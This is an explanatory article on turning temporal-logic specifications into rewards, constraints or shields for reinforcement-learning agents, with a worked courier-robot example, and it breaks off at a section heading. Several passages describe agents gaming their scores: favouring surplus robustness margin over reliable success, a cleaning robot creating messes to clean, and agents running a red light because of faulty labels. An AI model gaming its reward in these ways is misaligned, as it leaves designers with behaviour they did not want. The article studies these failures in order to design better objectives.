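# Temporal-logic satisfaction as a constraint instead of a reward in reinforcement learning

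## What are the ways of using a temporal-logic formula in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act by trial and error. The designer usually states the goal as a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step and learns to maximize in total. Some goals are hard to express as a reward because they concern the order and timing of events, such as fetching the parcel before going to the depot, recharging every hour, or never entering the wet zone. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages that computer scientists first used to verify systems, can express such goals exactly. A formula is true or false of a whole run of behaviour. The designer can use this truth value as the reward, make the formula a condition that a policy must meet before its reward counts, or have a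 separate component enforce the formula as a rule while the agent acts.

### Runs, formulas and horizons

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each situation. Following a policy from the initial state produces a random sequence of states, called a run. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return of the run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

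A formula does not mention states directly. A labelling function maps each state (in some papers, each move between states) to the propositions that are true there, such as *wet* or *depot*. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines these propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four temporal operators:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- G p: p holds always.
- F p: p holds eventually.
- p U q: p holds until q does, and q does hold at some point.

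*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates some classic control exercises into temporal-logic formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart becomes G *up*, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there becomes F G *up*. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula G(F *red* ∧ F *yellow* ∧ F *green*) ∧ G ¬*blue*, which requires an agent to keep returning to the red, yellow and green regions forever and never touch the blue one. Every run makes the formula either true or false, so every policy has a satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run produced by the policy makes the formula true.

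Signal temporal logic (STL) extends the temporal operators to real-valued signals, such as position or speed, and gives them explicit time bounds. Its basic statements are inequalities on the signal. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), Aksaray, Jones and colleagues give the example task "visit regions A and B every 3 minutes over a 10-minute mission", which is written G≤7 (F≤3 A ∧ F≤3 B). Here F≤3 means "at some time within the next 3 minutes" and G≤7 means "at all times in the next 7 minutes". A three-minute window starts at every moment up to minute 7, so ten minutes of signal are enough to determine whether the formula holds. This duration is the formula's horizon length. STL also defines a robustness degree, computed from nested minima and maxima over the inequalities. It is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails,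 and its size measures by how much. Of two example signals in the paper, one satisfies the formula with a robustness of 0.35, while the other misses region B in the first window and has a robustness of −1.

How much of a run an observer must see to know whether it satisfies a formula depends on the formula. Any violation of a safety formula shows after finitely many steps, and nothing later can repair it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank whose level must not drop below one litre, and a more complex one of a valve that must stay open for three seconds once it has opened. With an "eventually" formula such as F *depot*, a finite run can prove success, since the robot only has to reach the depot once, but it can't prove failure, because the robot might arrive at the next step. No finite run can prove either success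 or failure for G F *depot*, which requires the robot to keep returning to the depot forever.

A deadline removes the difficulty, because the formula "reach the depot within T steps" is violated if the agent hasn't arrived by step T. Yang and colleagues call such a formula finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide it. Training episodes are finite, and some researchers adapt the logic to them. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses LTL over finite traces because its episodes stop at a fixed last step. In that logic, X p is false at the last step, whatever p is, because there is no next step. Ordinary LTL assumes there is always a next step, so the same formula can have a different truth value at the end of an episode.

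### How a monitor turns history into state

A formula about a whole run is a poor fit for a learner that chooses its action from the present state alone. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* with a grid of 12 by 9 cells, in which a robot must go to a coffee machine and then to an office. In one successful run, the robot starts at cell (4,6), steps left to the machine, steps back to (4,6) and goes down two cells to the office. The correct move from (4,6) is left on the first visit and down on the second, but the robot can't distinguish the two visits by its position alone.

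The missing information comes from a monitor, an automaton that reads the labels during the run and tracks progress towards satisfying or violating the formula. If we leave out ways to fail, the monitor for the coffee task needs only three states: q₀ (no coffee yet), q₁ (coffee fetched) and q₂ (done). The label *coffee* moves the monitor from q₀ to q₁, and the label *office* moves it from q₁ to q₂. Otherwise the state stays the same.

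| Step | Cell | Label | Monitor state after reading the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4,6) | none | q₀ |
| 1 | (3,6) | coffee | q₁ |
| 2 | (4,6) | none | q₁ |
| 3 | (4,5) | none | q₁ |
| 4 | (4,4) | office | q₂ |

Each state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and a monitor state. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), then in the product it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the state the monitor enters from q on reading the label of that move. Any other q′ has probability zero. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the product this way for reward machines, which are monitors that also output a reward on each transition. The two visits to (4,6) are now different states, ((4,6), q₀) and ((4,6), q₁), so a policy can choose left in one and down in the other. A reward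 of 1 for entering q₂ no longer depends on history, so standard learning algorithms apply.

Adding the monitor enlarges the state space from 108 cells to at most 324 pairs of cell and monitor state. Nobody has to write out these pairs, because the agent can update the monitor from the labels it reads as it goes, as *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) points out. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to do this.

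Formulas whose satisfaction cannot be decided from a finite run need a different acceptance rule. Shah and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, in which a run satisfies the formula if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds its product MDP from the same kind of automaton. Such automata are hard to construct for STL because of its time bounds, so Aksaray and colleagues instead define the learner's state as the last τ environment states, where τ is long enough to check the inner part of the formula. The number of such histories can grow exponentially with τ.

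### Five uses of a formula

In the table, φ is the formula, ρ is its robustness degree on a run, and P(φ) is the probability that a run of the policy satisfies φ. R is the policy's expected return from the task reward, which is separate from the formula and measures something like speed or energy saved.

| Use of the formula | What the learner maximises | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Graded reward | The expected value of ρ, or of another score for how well φ holds | Nothing |
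| Probability to maximise | P(φ) | Nothing |
| Constraint | R | P(φ) at or above a threshold that the designer chooses |
| Higher-ranked objective | R | P(φ) at its highest attainable value, or within a small slack of it |
| Shield | R | The actions allowed in each situation, which a component outside the learner determines from φ and a model of the environment |

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) pose the first two uses as separate problems for the same robot. One is to find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, and the other is to find the policy with the highest average robustness. Neither problem involves a task reward.

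*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) uses the formula as a constraint. The goal is to maximize reward while keeping the probability of satisfying the formula above a chosen threshold in every episode of learning, including the first. An agent with no prior knowledge could not guarantee this, so the method assumes that the agent knows in advance which next states are possible after each action and which of them are sufficiently likely.

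Ranking objectives needs no threshold. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines ranking as successive filtering, which starts with all policies, keeps those whose value on the top objective is within a slack ε₁ of the best, and then applies the next objective only to the remaining policies. Shah and colleagues also rank objectives, although they describe their problem as "LTL-constrained", because they maximise the task reward among the policies with the highest attainable satisfaction probability. With a threshold of 0.95, the learner can accept a satisfaction probability of 0.96 instead of 0.99 if the reward is better, which a strict ranking forbids.

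A shield acts on individual decisions, while the other uses act on the policy as a whole. Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions at each step, or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices. Their shields cover safety formulas. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) extends enforcement during learning to STL tasks such as recharging periodically and visiting a region within a time limit. The method uses control barrier functions, which are conditions on the control input that keep a system inside a permitted set of states.

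### Three gaps that a learner can exploit

A learner favours whatever raises the quantity it trains on. Proxy exploitation means raising a measured score without improving what the score stands for. This can happen in three places when a temporal-logic formula is used.

A learner that trains on something other than the satisfaction probability can improve its score without satisfying the formula more often. *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) notes that in a random environment, satisfaction is a yes-or-no random variable and robustness is a real-valued one. Average robustness can therefore rise because successful runs succeed by a wider margin, even if just as many runs fail. Jones and colleagues prove that the two objectives lead to the same satisfaction probability only for certain systems and under stated assumptions. Other scores can track satisfaction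 even less closely. The sign of the original robustness degree shows whether the formula holds, but according to *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), most of the measures that were then recent gave up this property to make computation or optimisation easier.

The same gap appears when the reward is the sum of a task reward and a formula reward. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on such a sum in the world of coloured regions, with extra task reward for visiting small purple patches. The agent received the formula reward only after a complete tour of the red, yellow and green regions. Random exploration rarely completes that tour, so the agent learned to visit the purple patches and ignored the formula.

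A policy can also satisfy the formula with certainty and still not do what the designer wanted, because the formula does not capture the designer's intention. One well-studied form of this problem is vacuous satisfaction. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example of "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which holds in a system that never makes a request. They are writing about the verification of finished systems, and they call the problem serious in practice. It is worse in learning, because a learner may find that avoiding requests is the easiest way to comply. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* therefore sets out to measure vacuity in learned policies.

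Misreading formulas is another source of the same gap. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested how well researchers and learners translate between LTL and English, using three written surveys and one think-aloud round over two years. It found several misconceptions that matter to people who write or read such formulas.

The third gap is between the labels and the world. The monitor receives only the output of the labelling function. Methods usually assume that this function is perfect, which Parac and colleagues describe as a key limitation because real sensors and classifiers make errors. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a mining robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. The robot assigns a 0.6 probability of gold to a nearby cell that actually contains pyrite. A monitor that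 rounds this belief up to "gold" registers success, and robots with such a monitor often dug at that cell and went straight to the depot.

Keeping probabilities instead of rounding them does not by itself help. Suppose the robot believes that a cell holds gold with probability 0.3 and treats each dig as an independent trial. Its belief that it has dug up gold then rises to 0.51 after two digs and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, even though a second dig can only bring up the same mineral as the first. Robots that reasoned this way dug in the same cell repeatedly. In a driving task from the same paper, the agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the traffic light when it reverses through the junction. Agents whose monitor rounded its guesses often reversed through the red light, which was faster than waiting.

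These agents trained on rewards computed from the true labels, so a wrong belief about the monitor's state was enough to produce the behaviour. If the faulty labels had also determined the reward, the reward would have given no signal to correct it.

### A courier with three routes

An invented example lets us compare the five uses by calculation. A courier robot must reach a depot by a deadline T and stay out of a wet zone, written F≤T *depot* ∧ G≤T ¬*wet*. The robot parks once it arrives. Its monitor has a clock and three states (under way, delivered, failed). The monitor moves to "failed" when the label *wet* occurs, or when the clock passes T while the robot is still under way.

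At the start of a run, the robot commits to one of three routes, so a policy is either a choice of route or a random draw with fixed probabilities. The railed route holds the robot on a track that passes close to the wet zone. The open route crosses a wide floor with plenty of clearance, but the robot occasionally skids a long way. The middle route lies between the two.

| Route | Satisfaction probability | Robustness when satisfied | Robustness when violated | Task reward |
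|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railed | 0.99 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 4 |
| Middle | 0.96 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 5 |
| Open | 0.90 | +1.0 | −0.5 | 10 |

Robustness is measured in metres and takes only the two values given for each route. The task reward is the expected return over all runs on the route, including failed ones. The satisfaction probabilities describe what actually happens on the floor. The robot's sensors report *wet* and *depot* correctly unless a calculation assumes otherwise.

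## What happens when the degree of satisfaction is the reward?

The most direct way to train an agent on an STL formula is to use the robustness degree of each run as the reward. A run that narrowly misses the goal then gets a higher reward than one that fails badly, so the agent gets useful feedback long before its first success. But the agent also gets a higher reward for succeeding by a wide margin than for succeeding narrowly, which can lead it to a policy that violates the formula more often.

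### How to compute the robustness degree

The computation starts from the inequalities in the formula and works outwards:

- An inequality f(s) < d has robustness d − f(s), the distance to the threshold.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose the courier has four steps to reach the depot, and counts as arrived when it is within 1.5 metres of the depot's centre. Its margin for *depot* is 1.5 minus its distance from the centre. Its margin for ¬*wet* is its distance from the edge of the wet zone, and is negative inside the zone.

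| Step | Distance to depot (m) | Margin for *depot* | Margin for ¬*wet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | −2.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

"Eventually *depot*" has robustness 1.2, the largest value in its column, and "always ¬*wet*" has robustness 0.2, the smallest value in its column. The whole formula joins the two with "and", so its robustness is the smaller value, 0.2. If we shift the robot by less than 0.2 metres at every step, the formula still holds. If the robot slides 0.1 metres into the wet zone at step 2, the robustness drops to −0.1, however well the other steps go.

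### Turning robustness into a reward for each step

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. It needs a return that is a sum of per-step rewards, but robustness is a minimum or maximum over the whole run. In the example, four of the five clearances have no effect on the result. Aksaray and colleagues point out two other obstacles. Robustness cannot be computed until the run is long enough to decide the formula, and the best action can depend on how much time is left. An agent just outside its target must move in if one step remains, but can move away first if many remain.

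Jones and colleagues avoid the sum by waiting until the episode ends and then updating their estimates backwards. For an "eventually" formula, the value of a step is the larger of its own robustness and the discounted value of the next step. Aksaray and colleagues keep ordinary Q-learning and approximate the maximum with a log-sum-exp function:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ)) ≤ max(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1/β) log n

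The constant β controls the approximation's accuracy. The same approximation works for a minimum with the signs reversed. For the five clearances in the table and β = 10, it gives 0.195 instead of the true minimum of 0.2.

The logarithm now contains a sum over steps. Aksaray and colleagues drop the logarithm, on the grounds that it never changes which of two values is larger, and use the terms of the sum as rewards. If r is the robustness of the inner formula over the most recent states, the agent receives exp(βr) at each step for an "eventually" formula and −exp(−βr) for an "always" formula. A larger β makes the approximation tighter but slows learning, because the largest rewards become enormous. Their experiments use β = 50.

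### Why the courier takes the open route

For a policy that satisfies the formula with probability p, expected robustness is p times the average margin of the successful runs, minus (1 − p) times the average shortfall of the failed ones. The courier's three routes score as follows:

- Railed: 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.197
- Middle: 0.96 × 0.4 − 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.376
- Open: 0.90 × 1.0 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.85

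An agent that maximises expected robustness takes the open route and fails in one run out of ten. On the railed route, it would fail in one out of a hundred.

The open route scores best because its successes earn surplus margin. Over a hundred runs, the ninety successes add 90 metres of robustness and the ten failures subtract only 5. The middle route would be the first to overtake it, and only if the failures ended more than 5.2 metres inside the wet zone. If the designer only cares whether the parcel arrives dry, a clearance of one metre is worth no more than a clearance of 0.2 metres, but its reward is five times as large. The robustness degree is correct for every run, but averaging it across runs introduces the error, which makes this a case of proxy exploitation.

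Learners do pursue surplus margin when they can. In a task from Aksaray and colleagues, an agent had seven steps to reach a corner region of a 36-cell grid. The policy trained on robustness tended to go to the deepest cell of the region and averaged a robustness of 1.497, against 0.523 for a policy trained on satisfaction. Going deeper did not make the agent less reliable in this task, since both policies succeeded in practically every run. On the courier's floor, pursuing the extra margin results in nine fewer successes per hundred runs.

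Exponential rewards drop the logarithm, which is harmless if each policy always produces the same run. With random runs it changes the objective, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. The constant β, which was meant to control accuracy, now determines how cautious the robot is. The courier example shows this if we use only the "always" half of the formula, treat the robustness values of the three routes as clearances from the wet zone, and count only the worst step of each run. With β = 10, the expected penalty is 0.16 on the railed route, 0.31 on the middle route and 14.8 on the open route, so the learner takes the railed one. With β = 1, the penalties are 0.82, 0.69 and 0.50, so it takes the open one.

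This also undermines Aksaray and colleagues' guarantee that the learned policy's expected robustness is at most (1/β) log n below the best possible for a run of n steps. With β = 10 and five steps, the bound is 0.16 metres, but the railed route's expected robustness is 0.65 metres below the open route's. Departing from expected robustness makes the robot safer here, but does the opposite for "eventually" formulas, because the exponential then applies to the gains. With β = 10, a success with a margin of 1.0 gets about 3,000 times the reward of one with a margin of 0.2.

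### The case for robustness rewards

Li, Vasile and Belta (*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, 2016) proposed robustness as a remedy for reward hacking, their term for when hand-written rewards fail to capture what the designer wants. Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up and learns to make messes first. A hand-written reward for a complex task is usually a weighted sum of several terms, and badly chosen weights can make the robot neglect part of the task. Robustness needs no such weights, and any run with a value above zero satisfies the formula. The minimum also directs learning to whichever part of the task is currently worst, since improving any other part doesn't raise the score.

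Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with three joints. In the easier task, reaching a goal without touching two obstacles, a well-tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. In the harder task, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order, and robustness did considerably better than both hand-written rewards. However, they scored every policy by its robustness, which was the training reward for only one of the methods compared.

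Their trial on a physical robot used a more independent measure. A Baxter robot learned to put a slice of bread into a toaster, and the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials. The policy trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper. This is good evidence that a policy can learn a task with several stages from robustness, but weak evidence about how reliable the trained policy is, because a policy as unreliable as the courier's open route would pass all ten trials 35% of the time.

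The strongest practical argument for rewarding the degree of satisfaction, or robustness, is that it gives partial credit. Jones et al. and Aksaray et al. each trained one agent to maximise the probability of satisfaction and another to maximise robustness, using the same number of episodes for both. The tasks were to reach a region by a deadline or to keep visiting two regions at short intervals.

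| Experiment | Training episodes | Satisfaction when trained on probability | Satisfaction when trained on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, reaching a region | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Jones and colleagues, repeated visits | 1,200 | 0 | 1 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, reaching a region | 1,700 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, repeated visits | 2,000 | 0.732 | 0.936 |

Both papers attribute the results for repeated visits to how the reward treats near misses. If the reward depends only on satisfaction, an agent that almost keeps up the required rhythm gets no more than one that wanders, so it has to search at random until it happens to satisfy the whole formula. Robustness gives the near miss a higher reward, which guides the search.

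These results show an advantage in learning speed. As Jones and colleagues note, the agent trained on probability would do at least as well with unlimited training. The baseline in the other paper also doesn't quite maximise probability. With β = 50, its reward for an "always" formula is about −1 at each step where the inner formula fails and almost zero otherwise, so the agent minimises the expected number of bad steps rather than the chance of having any.

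Robustness also ranks policies when none can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, so a probability maximiser may return any of them. A robustness maximiser gets as close as possible to satisfying the formula, according to Jones and colleagues. If the formula has several parts, though, the closest policy can be one the designer would reject. Suppose the courier's deadline is too short, and the best dry route ends 3 metres short of the depot area, giving a robustness of −3. A shortcut that goes 0.8 metres into the wet zone and ends 1 metre short has a robustness of −1, because only the worst part counts. The robot therefore enters the wet zone, which it could have avoided, to end 2 metres closer to the depot area.

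### Where the proof of agreement stops applying

Jones and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises robustness can also maximise the probability of satisfaction, but only for "eventually" formulas and under three assumptions. First, each state of the model, which is a short history of visited regions, must either always satisfy the inner formula or never satisfy it. Second, robustness must be bounded. Third, for any level of robustness, states nearer to the satisfying set, or deeper inside it, must have at least as great a chance of exceeding that level as states further out.

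The proof expresses expected robustness in terms of p, as in the courier calculation, and shows that its derivative with respect to p is positive. This derivative holds the average margin and the average shortfall fixed, but switching policies can change all three at once. When the courier switches from the railed route to the open one, p falls from 0.99 to 0.90 while the margin rises from 0.2 to 1.0.

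The courier's formula contains an "always" part, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the same problem can occur with "eventually" alone. A goal region might have a shallow strip that the robot reaches 99% of the time and a deep part that it reaches 90% of the time, with too little time to try both. Deeper states have higher robustness, as the third assumption requires. If the margins and shortfalls are the same as for the railed and open routes, the robustness maximiser still heads for the deep part. The conclusion therefore needs a further condition, that no policy can increase its margin by accepting a lower probability of satisfying the formula.

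This condition is realistic in some tasks. Jones and colleagues explain the close agreement in their first experiment by noting that a robot deep inside a region is less likely to drift out of it. Clearance protects against disturbances, so if every policy faces the same disturbances, the policy with more clearance will often be more reliable. Clearance is not a dependable guide to reliability on the courier's routes, because the robot skids further on the open floor than on the rails.

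### Capped, squashed and event-based rewards

An obvious fix is to limit how much reward a large margin can add, either by capping the margin or by squashing it with a curve that levels off. The table shows both fixes applied to the courier. Each squashed score is the probability that the formula would still hold if a random error, uniform between the stated limits, were added to the run's robustness.

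| Score | Railed | Middle | Open | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected robustness | 0.197 | 0.376 | 0.85 | Open |
| Robustness capped at 0.5 m | 0.197 | 0.376 | 0.40 | Open |
| Robustness capped at 0.2 m | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.13 | Railed |
| Squashed, error up to ±0.5 m | 0.697 | 0.876 | 0.90 | Open |
| Squashed, error up to ±0.1 m | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | Railed |

The agent chooses the railed route only if the cap is below about 0.21 metres, which is barely more than that route's own margin. A designer who doesn't yet know the available routes can't set the cap with confidence.

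*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) limits each proposition's label to a value between 0 and 1. A monitor with memory registers computes the formula's current value and gives it to the agent as reward at every step. If a run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less at each step for the rest of the run. The agent can't make up for the violation with later rewards, but it keeps the rewards it has already received. If the fixed reward is zero, a violation near the end of a run therefore reduces the total reward only slightly.

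The values also no longer show whether the formula holds. In the cart-pole task, where a cart balances a pole and must stay near position 2, the graded label for the goal is the position divided by 2. A cart that stops at 1.8 earns 90% of the available value at every step, even though it fails the true-or-false version of the label, which requires it to be within 0.1 of the goal.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their graded monitors with true-or-false monitors in twelve environments. The graded monitors led to higher average task completion in eleven of them, and sometimes much higher, as in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm (94.8% against 4.8%). In the Frozen Lake grid world, they averaged 59.0% against 62.2% for the true-or-false monitors, which contradicts the abstract's claim that graded monitors consistently do at least as well. The environments' original hand-written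 rewards beat the graded monitors in nine of the twelve. Task completion is itself a graded score, and for the cart-pole it is the average of the two graded labels. The experiments therefore support the claim of faster learning but can't show whether the agents satisfied their formulas more often.

Another approach uses robustness only to detect events. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) let a reward machine change state when the robustness of a short formula crosses a threshold, and they set the reward for each transition by hand. Extra margin beyond the threshold adds no reward, which removes the courier's problem. But the designer must again choose rewards that make the whole task worth doing.

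An experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues shows how partial credit can hold a learner back. A cart had to visit region A and then move to region B and stay there, while balancing its pole. It received a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some of the ten training runs produced policies that stayed around A and collected about 800 in total, although completing the task was worth about 3,000. The rewards were set by hand and were highest for the full task, so the learner was stuck at a local optimum rather than exploiting a flaw in the score. The researchers fixed this with a second machine, which ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side of the track for 300 steps in a row. All ten runs then learned the full task. The fix worked because the researchers had already seen the unwanted behaviour and could write a formula for it.

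Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, reject expected robustness as an objective because, as in the courier's problem, a policy can be very robust on a few runs and still violate the formula often. They aim for satisfaction probability instead. Margins affect this objective only through the squashing curve, which they apply to each inequality as if its reading contained random noise. In simulated control tasks, they report higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness than earlier methods that used robustness as the reward.

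How much this narrows the gap depends on the assumed noise. If readings do vary by half a metre, a robot is right to give something up for more clearance. The courier's satisfaction probabilities already include everything that happens on the floor, so this noise would be fictitious, and assuming it would lead the courier back to the open route.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with certainty. The proof doesn't cover lower returns, and in a random environment there may be no policy that reaches 1. This matters for conjunctions, because the machine tracks each part separately and gives the average of the results as the reward. A policy that always satisfies one of two parts and never the other has a return of about 0.5 and a satisfaction probability of zero. A policy that satisfies both parts in 40% of runs and neither part in the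 rest has a return of about 0.4, so maximizing the return favors the first policy, which never satisfies the formula.

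## What changes when the agent maximises the probability of satisfaction?

Under a robustness reward, the courier takes the open route because a wide clearance earns more than a narrow one. If a run instead earns 1 when it satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't, a policy with satisfaction probability p has an expected reward of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so maximising expected reward is the same as maximising satisfaction probability. The railed route scores 0.99, the middle route 0.96 and the open route 0.90. Even if the open route's clearance grew from one metre to ten, its score would stay at 0.90, because the reward depends only on whether the run satisfies the formula.

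The agent still maximises, however, and only satisfaction counts towards its score. It takes the railed route, with a task reward of 4, over the open route, with a task reward of 10, and would do so even if the railed route's satisfaction probability were only 0.001 higher. If two routes each satisfied the formula in 99% of runs, the agent might take either, even if one used ten times as much energy.

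Formulas about unending behaviour, such as G F *depot*, leave even more of the agent's behaviour unspecified. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the frequency of visits doesn't affect whether such formulas are satisfied. A policy that always returns to the depot every ten steps is better than one that stays at the depot in half of its runs and never reaches it in the other half. Similarly, a robot that returns once a year is as good as one that returns every hour. A designer who wants hourly visits has to specify that interval in the formula.

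### From the formula to a reward

The courier's formula has a deadline, so its monitor reaches "delivered" or "failed" by step T at the latest, and a single reward of 1 for entering "delivered" is enough. A patrol formula such as G F *depot* ∧ G ¬*wet* has no moment of success, so the learner needs rewards along the way. The usual method has three steps:

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, which is a monitor with some accepting transitions. A run satisfies the formula if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The patrol formula needs two monitor states, "safe" and "trap". The label *wet* moves the monitor from "safe" to "trap" for good. In "safe", every reading of *depot* without *wet* is an accepting transition.
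2. Form the product MDP from the environment and this automaton.
3. Reward the agent for accepting transitions and run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

Some formulas complicate the first step. F G *depot* requires the robot to eventually reach the depot and stay there forever, but nothing in the past shows whether it has arrived for good. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has an initial part without accepting transitions and a final part that contains all of them. A jump from the initial part to the final part represents a guess that the permanent stay has begun. In the product MDP, the agent makes this jump with an extra action that changes the monitor's state but doesn't move the robot. If the robot later leaves the depot, the guess was wrong and the run fails.

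The agent chooses when to make the guess, and a bad guess can cause a satisfying run to be recorded as a failure but never a violation to be recorded as a success. Hahn and colleagues also rely on an earlier theorem that, for a suitable translation, some policy in the product reaches the highest satisfaction probability possible in the environment.

The product also simplifies an infinite task. An accepting end component is a set of product states that contains an accepting transition and in which the agent can stay forever, moving between all the states. Once inside, the agent can take that transition infinitely often. The highest satisfaction probability equals the highest probability of reaching such a component and staying there. A designer who knew the transition probabilities could compute the best policy directly, but a learner doesn't know them and has to rely on the rewards in the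 third step, which introduce the errors.

### Rewards that select the wrong policy

The first rewards of this kind came from Rabin automata, whose acceptance rule is a list of pairs. Each pair has some transitions that must occur infinitely often and others that may occur only finitely often. A run satisfies the formula if it meets at least one pair's conditions. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed training the agent on one pair at a time, with a positive reward for that pair's required transitions and a penalty for its restricted ones.

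Hahn and colleagues show how this can fail on a square of four cells. The robot starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells are labelled g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The robot must settle in either g₀ or g₁ forever. It can rest, or it can "go", which takes it to its horizontal neighbour with probability p and to its vertical neighbour otherwise. A policy that goes once and then rests always succeeds. But one Rabin pair rewards settling in g₀ and the other rewards settling in g₁, so neither reward covers both outcomes. With p = ½, an agent trained on the g₀ reward goes again if it lands in g₁, and half the time that move takes it into the forbidden corner. It succeeds two thirds of the time, and training on the other pair gives the same result.

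Büchi automata have no pairs to choose between, but Hahn and colleagues show that a fixed reward for each accepting transition can also mislead the agent. For example, a robot might have to choose between a safe branch, where it is certain to pass the goal every third step, and a risky branch, where it passes the goal at every step with probability 0.9 and never passes it with probability 0.1. The average reward per step is about 0.33 on the safe branch and 0.9 on the risky one. The robot therefore takes the risky branch and fails in one run out of ten, because the reward depends on how often it passes the goal, while satisfying the formula does not.

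They let each accepting transition end the run with a small probability 1 − ζ, and reward the agent only when the run ends this way. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions ends this way with probability 1, whether the transitions come at every step or every third step. The safe branch now scores 1 and the risky branch 0.9, their true satisfaction probabilities.

The remaining error comes from runs that take some accepting transitions and then fail. A run with k of them has already collected the reward with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 20, this is 0.88 if ζ = 0.9, but only 0.002 if ζ = 0.9999. Hahn and colleagues show that a policy's score lies between a and a + (1 − ζ)f, where a is its satisfaction probability in the product and f is the expected number of accepting transitions before its run settles into its final component. The best policy therefore scores highest if (1 − ζ)f is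 always smaller than the gap in a between the best policy and the next best. With a gap of 0.03, as between the courier's railed and middle routes, and f up to 20, this requires ζ above 0.9985. The theorem shows that a good ζ exists but not how to find it, since the agent knows neither the gap nor f in advance. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

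The experiments cover 21 small models, the largest with 122 environment states and 9 automaton states. In every one, the learner's value for the highest satisfaction probability matched that of a model checker, which computes it from the full model. One model offers two chains of states, one that has accepting transitions throughout but ends in failure, and another that has none until it reaches permanent success. After 20,000 episodes with a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two as equally good, and the resulting mixed policy satisfied the formula half the time. Above a certain ζ, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1, but the estimate for the failing chain reached its true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999. In theory, any ζ should have worked for this model, so limited numerical precision can require a much higher value than the theorem does.

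### A reward for each unfinished part

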